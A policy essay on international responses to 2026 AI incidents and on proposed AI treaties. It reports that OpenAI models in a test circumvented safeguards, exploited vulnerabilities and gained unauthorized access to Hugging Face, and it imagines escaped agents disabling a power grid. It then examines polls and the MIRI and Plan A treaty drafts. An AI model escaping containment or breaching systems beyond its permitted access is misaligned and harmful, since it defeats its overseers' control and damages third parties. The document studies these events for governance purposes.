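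The Call is open to further leaders, but the Finnish presidency's published list has only the 22 original names. Leaders from 31 countries, including Romania, which is not on the list, took part in an online meeting about the Call on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Experts from interested countries are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

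UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and, on the same day, the first thematic brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel can inform governments but cannot oblige them to act. Five days earlier, Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

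### The American and Chinese channel

Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement of this. The announcements match closely, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about systems that far surpass people.

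The channel resembles the 1963 hotline in purpose, but the governments had settled far fewer of its details. According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. It also did not name the agencies that would run the channel, as the news site Arab48 (2026) notes. An official in Washington who learned that an American model had got into a Chinese bank would need to know whom to call and how much to admit.

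Trump and Xi also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The governments made more progress on conventional military risks, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

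The next exchange was due by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said there that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account repeated the language about human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, saying the two sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

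### Promises from companies

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Outside auditors might well have questioned OpenAI's decision to restart its tests so soon after the July outage. But the accord is between a government and companies, and it places no duty on China or any other state.

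French President Emmanuel Macron organised the Paris Call of 9 November. Its signatories affirm a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Under the declaration, developers should disclose known risks and have a way to interrupt their models, and evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement.

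The Paris Call brought in governments that had stayed out of the September call. Britain's prime minister joined Macron's online meeting and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Macron said 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the time of a UN summit in Barbados later in November.

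dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron also suggested a stronger measure, requiring companies to accept the Call's principles in order to gain access to markets. This is still only a suggestion, but if enough large economies adopted it, a voluntary text would begin to work like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

### How much did the incidents cause?

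Several of these steps would probably have happened without the breach. The June order and the export controls preceded it, and the United States and China had been discussing AI since at least May. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission and cited the incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft was dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had told anyone about the breach.

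The bill is a good example of what Kingdon described, a proposal that its supporters had ready and then attached to an event. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. But it fits the event poorly, because it might not have required OpenAI to report the breach that its sponsors cited. Developers would have to report only certain grave incidents, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when these happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's models were in a structured test at the time.

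The incidents more plausibly led to the Call for Control. Its second paragraph on risk describes AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". It does not name Hugging Face, but informed readers would have recognized the reference. But the next sentence cites warnings from scientists and executives, and when asked about the reason for the call, Støre pointed to the concerns of people from AI companies.

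The timing supports Støre's explanation. The Call came two months after OpenAI's admission but only 13 days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. A prime minister who had paid little attention to a hacked software site in July would have found these statements much harder to ignore.

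The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate because each made the other more persuasive. The prediction that people will lose control of AI sounded more plausible just after an AI company had lost control of some. Without insiders' public warnings about what the breach could lead to, it might have interested only security specialists. My guess is that the warnings determined when leaders acted and the incidents influenced what they asked for, but we can't know how September would have gone without one of them.

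There is some evidence for this in the talks between the United States and China. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models out of the wrong hands. By September, according to Arab48, he was listing uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents among the risks the two sides had discussed, along with cyberattacks by non-state groups. But the announcements mention only future incidents.

Before EU leaders met in November, Finland and Estonia wrote to ask for a plan to deal with serious AI incidents. Hungary had already proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* connects these worries to the summer's escapes. All these proposals concern how to respond and whom to tell, which governments also found easiest to agree on after Chernobyl.

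### Quick attention and no limits

These reactions offer some encouragement to people who expect a shock to lead to a treaty. Within ten weeks of a breach that killed nobody and did little damage, 20 countries had asked for an international institution. The two leading powers then agreed on an incident channel. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers took eight months to agree on their hotline, although that agreement also covered how it would operate. In February, an American official "totally" rejected global governance of AI. By November, the president was at least talking about joint guardrails.

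The AI incidents of 2026 changed a lot despite causing little harm, so a disaster might change far more. The incidents worked as warning shots because leaders were reacting to what they suggested about later systems.

However, none of these steps limits what anyone may build. The United States and China did not sign the Call at its launch, and Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. After the summit he again refused to slow down, citing the American lead over China. A worse breach would not have removed that lead. The incidents also did not produce binding rules at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

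Some critics think seeking an agreement is a mistake. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that Europe and the United States could punish those companies now under existing laws against computer attacks. Prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness, he says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Such penalties would be a sensible response to careless testing, but they would do less about a company that tested carefully and still built something dangerous.

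The events of 2026 went partway through the five steps from disaster to treaty. There was a small disaster, and its cause was unusually clear. Rival governments became somewhat alarmed, partly about the same danger, but they did not reach the next step, which is to prefer joint restraint to competition. The breach was too mild to show whether a catastrophe would fail at the same step, but it does show that the main players can still want to race after investigators have established the cause beyond doubt.

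### If the target had been a power grid

If agents like those in July shut down a large region's electricity for a week in winter, people would die in cold homes and in hospitals whose generators ran out of fuel. Hardly anyone outside the industry felt the loss of some datasets at Hugging Face, but everyone in the region would feel the blackout. Neighbouring countries on the same grid might lose power too, and leaders would have to respond within hours.

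Governments would probably start by asking who caused the incident. If a model escaped during a company's test, the obvious remedy is to regulate how companies test and contain their models. When a criminal group or foreign state carries out an attack, AI looks like merely the weapon. Governments already use arrests, sanctions and retaliation against attackers, and none of these requires a treaty on AI.

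Deliberate attacks of this kind may be near. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told a security conference in August that attackers would soon use groups of cooperating agents, as the company's models had done by accident.

A government might also mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it sees a 60% chance that a rival state was responsible, a 30% chance that criminals were, and a 10% chance that a test escaped. Evidence that AI agents did the damage hardly helps it choose between these explanations, since all three could involve agents. But suppose also that a company whose test escaped might admit it within a week, as OpenAI did, and that the chance of this is 50%. If a week passes without an admission, the chance of an accident falls to about 5% and the chance that the rival did it rises to 63%. A company that hides its mistake could therefore make its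 own country look guilty of an attack.

The new channel could matter most here, because one government could use it to tell the other that a model had escaped and hand over records that would help stop it. But the first government would have to know about the escape, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until six days after the breach ended. The other government would also have to believe the explanation while its citizens were without electricity.

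Demand for AI defences would grow after a catastrophe, whoever was to blame. Hugging Face investigated the July breach largely with its own AI. OpenAI then gave it special access to models to help strengthen its security, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI's engineers recommended automated patching to keep up with automated attackers. An electricity company would get the same advice after a blackout and would be foolish to ignore it. Many officials would then see a ban on more capable models as disarming the defenders, especially if the attacker had used an open-weight model, because a ban couldn't remove the copies already downloaded.

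OpenAI also slowed its research to tighten security, which suggests that a frightened company will accept some delay. A government could make such precautions compulsory, for example by requiring developers to prove that a test environment is secure before they put a dangerous model in it. The United States and China could both adopt that rule without either falling behind the other. Both would have a reason to, because a model that escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou could get into either country's power grid.

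## Polls and exercises: what publics and experts say they would support

Americans who have negotiated with China doubt that talks on AI would get far, even where both countries would benefit. In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat doing research at the think tank GovAI, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. Kimmel also polled six people involved in "Track II" dialogues on AI safety, which are unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

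Each person rated twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above even odds: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. The leading topics on feasibility and value combined were AI's potential help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar attacks, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state groups, and nuclear risk.

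Neither of the two topics the officials considered feasible would limit what anyone may build, and a productive dialogue is much easier to achieve than a treaty. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

The officials' pessimism has a basis in past dealings between the US and China. China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015, the two governments promised not to support hacking intended to give their companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge the intent behind a hack.

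Thirteen people are too few to show what former officials in general believe. If one of the seven changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3, which could move a topic across the midpoint. Even complete agreement among the seven would prove little, because if 35% of all such officials held the opposite view, a random sample of seven would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

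The sample was also not random, because Kimmel found the officials through professional connections and the Track II participants through connections and referrals. People who give their time to unofficial dialogues presumably think dialogue works, which may explain some of the gap between the groups. The poll is better evidence of the reasons experienced negotiators give than of how common those reasons are.

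No former Chinese officials rated the topics, but some Chinese specialists have publicly called for more talks. AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted to revive the official dialogue, but neither had to say what China would give up.

### What Americans say about a treaty

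The American public is far more favourable. The results below come from the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (2025) and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, which reports a Data for Progress poll.

| Pollster | When and whom | Proposal | Result |
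|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | February 2026, 2,509 adults | Work with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs" | 77% in favour |
| Program for Public Consultation | May–June 2026, 19,564 adults in competitive states and districts | The same treaty | 70–84% in favour, depending on the place |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55% for, 26% against |
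| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% agree |
| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% for, 25% against |

Nationally, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favour the treaty. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people on a proposal before asking their opinion, so these answers reflect some thought. But "regulate large-scale AI programs" could mean anything from reporting accidents to closing data centres, and people who said yes may have had the mildest version in mind.

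A survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, found that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% of voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

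A campaigner could accurately quote the 82% and an AI company the 21%. Together the figures suggest that most people want somebody to make AI safe and would accept a ban if nobody offered them anything else. After a disaster, governments could offer plenty of milder measures.

In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one.

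### Before and after the summer of 2026

Public opinion stayed roughly where it was after the July breach and the warnings that followed in September, which suggests that small shocks do not move it much. The best comparison is a question that Quinnipiac repeated, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That rise came before the incidents, and in September the figure was 53%.

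Polls on the pace of AI development don't suggest a surge either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told Economist/YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% told AP-NORC the same in October. Because the polls come from different pollsters, the seven-point fall may reflect only differences in method.

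Neither question mentions a treaty, and a question about daily life could easily miss a new fear of rogue AI. Still, the responses show little sign that a surge in public alarm pushed leaders into the steps they took that autumn.

Public opinion can shift within months without a disaster. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of Americans interviewed in February and March and again in June and July, almost entirely before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance.

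### Other countries, including China

Politico commissioned a poll in six countries in mid-September, just after the insiders' warnings. The pollster, Public First, asked whether AI is already advanced enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or development should continue for its benefits. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (To Pontiki, 2026) reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30% and 40% wanted development to continue. In several of these countries, more people accepted falling behind for the sake of safety than rejected it.

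A pause would win a plurality everywhere, but a majority in very few places. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48% of Americans supported a pause and 31% opposed it, while Trump voters were more closely split, with 44% in favor and 40% against.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the most useful evidence about China. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people saw pairs of hypothetical proposals and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

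People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but on average only about three points more likely if its rules were international. The differences between countries matter most for a treaty. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones.

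This can be consistent with 77% of Americans favouring a treaty. Most people may welcome a treaty but care much more about whether the rules make AI safe than about who writes them. A president who met the demand for safety with a purely American law would probably disappoint few of them.

Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Public opinion presumably constrains Chinese leaders less than elected ones, and on this evidence it would not push them towards a treaty.

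### Safety first, and ahead of China

Americans usually choose safety over speed when pollsters ask them about AI development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a poll TIME reported in 2024, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23% preferred to race.

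When pollsters ask separately about slowing AI and staying ahead of other countries, people tend to want both. According to the title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, but most of the 2,051 adults in that September poll also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the United States to be the AI leader. Nearly half of Trump voters in the Politico poll thought the country should avoid falling behind even if that meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026).

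A treaty is one of the few policies that could satisfy a voter who wants to slow AI development without falling behind China, because it would slow China down too. The same voter might oppose a slowdown that bound only American companies. That voter's support for a treaty would depend on believing that China was complying, and one credible report of cheating could end it.

### How people might react to a disaster

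Neither these polls nor Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included a scenario in which an AI disaster had already happened. They measure support for restraint in fairly normal times, so they don't show whether a catastrophe would increase that support or turn it into a demand for retaliation or faster development.

Indirect evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that people who see AI as riskier more strongly prefer safety over innovation. They also point out that opinion on nuclear energy is very sensitive to major events. A frightening event would therefore probably increase demand for safety rules. But the people who most preferred international rules already believed in cooperating on global problems even if it means giving up some sovereignty, and a disaster might not bring many others to that belief.

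Fear of AI can also go along with support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses. People who consider a technology dangerous may want their own military to have it. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits the worry that a shock could make leading in AI look more valuable.

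Public support for a treaty would depend heavily on who was to blame for the catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. An AI attack by terrorists or a foreign state would confirm the more common fear and direct anger at the attacker.

An experiment could test whether the cause of a disaster changes what people support. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Three would read about a deadly blackout, caused by an escaped American model, by terrorists or by China, and the fourth would read about no disaster. Everyone would then choose between a treaty, retaliation and faster work on defences. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about six percentage points. But what people say after reading a paragraph may be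 a poor guide to what they would want after a week without electricity.

Tabletop exercises come closer to real decisions than polls do, because officials have to respond to a crisis as it develops, with incomplete information and rivals who react. RAND used this method to study military escalation in its 2020 wargame on autonomous systems. A similar exercise on a treaty would have to cover the months after the emergency, when governments would negotiate, as well as the first day of restoring power and deterring an enemy.

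### Why a majority may not produce a treaty

In July 2023, 86% of American voters already believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 72% wanted to slow its development, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). That September, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Three years of such majorities have not produced a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, concedes that greater public concern does not necessarily change policy.

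A US majority for a treaty already exists, so a disaster would have to make people care enough to punish politicians who ignored them. At present, people have many different worries about AI. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Politicians can respond to the first two without negotiating with other countries. AP-NORC also found that 67% disapprove of how Trump handles AI, but few people think either party has an advantage on the issue, so angry voters have no obvious alternative.

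Even a strong national majority might not get a treaty through the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can block ratification.

The public and the negotiators may also disagree less than the polls suggest, because they are answering different questions. Pollsters ask people whether they would like a treaty, while Kimmel asked former officials whether talks would make progress. When an early survey, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, asked ordinary Americans how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on various AI problems, they were doubtful too. They thought cooperation was most likely on making AI systems' values match people's, and even there their average estimate was 48%.

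## Treaty drafts: what an AI counterpart of the NPT would contain

Pollsters mostly ask about an AI treaty without saying what it would contain. Several groups have worked out what one might require, and three of their designs cover most of the range, from a worldwide halt to keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

The proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty in 15 articles and discusses the precedents for each. Governments would stop the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues say the numbers in the draft are guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty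 does not yet exist.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a delay instead. Its scenario, Plan A, assumes that the United States makes good decisions and that other countries follow their own interests. Semafor thought it read a bit like a fairy tale. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the training of new models while people go on using existing ones. Most countries join a consortium by 2030. The members then let AI advance to the level of top human experts and hold it there until 2039 while researchers learn to make it trustworthy. Superintelligence follows from 2040.

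In Plan A, the two governments come together without a catastrophe. Washington acts after a series of warning shots, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls "Mythos moments", apparently a reference to Anthropic's Mythos models.

The non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is a list of policies rather than a treaty text, and it puts no limit on the great powers. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends the strategy, argues that because terrorists are hard to deter, powerful states would still want one another to keep track of their own chips, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own nuclear material.

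| Part | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited activity | Spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons | Building superintelligence or advancing towards it | Exceeding an agreed level of ability | Letting rogue actors obtain dangerous AI |
| Threshold | A nuclear explosive device | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | A ceiling that rises over time | No shared limit |
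| Classes of member | Five nuclear-weapon states and the rest | Equal limits, but vetoes for the US and China | The US and China lead, others mostly observe | None |
| Declarations | Nuclear material in non-nuclear states | All but small groups of AI chips | Nearly all AI chips | Location of high-end chips |
| Model weights | No equivalent | Limits on retraining old models | Frontier weights stay closed | Protection from theft |
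| Shared benefits | Civil nuclear technology | Supervised use of chips and existing AI | AI access, data centres and a share of the wealth | None promised |
| Inspectorate | IAEA | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Auditors from both sides | National authorities |
| Enforcement | Mostly the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Destruction of both sides' compute | Export controls, with sabotage to deter rival states |
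| Amendment | A majority that includes certain states | American and Chinese consent | Continuing negotiation | None |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice and loss of chips | Destruction of compute if the deal ends | None |

### A ban on something that does not exist

The NPT could forbid countries to spread or acquire nuclear weapons because it was already clear in 1968 what a nuclear weapon was. Nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether an AI can do that. Their draft therefore also bans steps that materially advance towards superintelligence. A developer that exceeds the draft's limits without permission is presumed to have been trying to build it.

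The draft's central limit is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP of training and two years to perform 10²⁴.

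Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so their draft limits training compute instead. Arms control has often relied on numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that navies had to scrap existing ships. The proposed AI limit is also below what some developers were using when the draft appeared. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

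A given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹. A developer could then train such a model on 16 H100s in about three days without telling anyone.

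Plan A's ceiling on ability would not become outdated in this way, but regulators would have to judge how capable each model was. They might not find out that a model exceeded the ceiling until its developer had trained it.

### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to keep the compute limit effective. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it on scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body would decide which of this work could continue under monitoring and which must stop. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

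The NPT, which promotes the exchange of civil nuclear knowledge, has nothing like this. The closest precedents are national laws, such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

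Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it in this case because one discovery can undo years of control over chips. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also think the number of people to watch is manageable, since the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and only a few of them might be needed to develop a new approach.

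AI's many uses make it hard to separate permitted research from prohibited research. The draft permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but a more efficient way to train a diagnostic model might also work for a general one. Nuclear law can rely on a physical difference, because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas AI researchers could use the same method for both permitted and prohibited work.

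Plan A does almost the reverse, requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that publication would give everyone any highly efficient method researchers found. The reader preferred to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearance and to have Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments could reduce this harm.

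Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it without the other knowing. Neither publication nor secrecy works well for a sudden discovery of this kind. Publication would help terrorists more, while secrecy would help governments that want to cheat, so the right choice depends partly on which of these the treaty is meant to stop.

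### Private chips and copied weights

The MIRI draft would give every member, including the United States and China, 120 days to bring all chip clusters above the limit into declared facilities. Each member would then update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The NPT, by contrast, exempts the United States, China and the other three nuclear-weapon states from safeguards.

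Private companies own most of these chips. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If an American owner refused, the government could take the chips and pay compensation. Investors would still lose heavily, because data centres built to train new models would mostly be limited to running old ones. The drafters admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

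Such monitoring also gives governments great power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. Worldwide, the plan allows 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that guarantee to keep no records, one-millionth of the 100 billion it allows for services without that guarantee. One Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with much more private compute, and that making training methods public and spreading frontier AI among more companies and countries would make abuse harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison with a "global panopticon".

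Scher and colleagues reply instead that, if no agreement stops it, the first superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting a new system of surveillance to prevent something they consider unlikely.

Model weights are harder for a treaty to control than chips or uranium because a country that hands them over may keep a copy. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more compute than the MIRI draft would allow, and the weights of many were public. The draft does not try to recall those weights, but it limits further training of old models to 10²³ FLOP. This would prevent large improvements, but anyone could still use the existing abilities of the public models.

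Plan A would make algorithms public but keep the weights of frontier models closed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes one reason for keeping weights closed besides the ease of removing safeguards: a secret project could use open-weight models to speed up its own research.

### Equal limits, unequal votes

The MIRI draft would hold the United States and China to the same limits on training as everyone else, whereas the NPT makes an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. The draft does give the United States and China other privileges.

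The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, though it could admit others. Each would have a veto. They would appoint the head of the technical body and could amend the agreement without a vote by anyone else. Their inspectors would have to approve, in writing, every training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition, so a Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both countries.

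Amending the NPT requires a majority of all its parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and nobody has ever done it. Scher and colleagues want faster decisions because AI changes faster than nuclear technology. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days before it needed the Council's approval.

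The veto weakens the agreement where it matters most, in China and the United States. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft does allow the two countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services, but they already do that.

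Plan A has even fewer rules for settling disagreements. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes a passage in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until both countries accept a ban. The critique questions whether governments would put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. The plan's author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals.

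That reply may be right about safety, but cautious officials also have to be willing to sign a treaty. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that even a closely monitored agreement requires trust in the inspectors, in the bodies that settle disputes, and in the other side not to use inspections for spying.

### What countries without frontier AI would get

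The MIRI draft goes further than the NPT's promise to negotiate on disarmament because it would require the leading powers to stop advancing AI immediately. It would also make countries without frontier AI safer from a superintelligence built by someone else.

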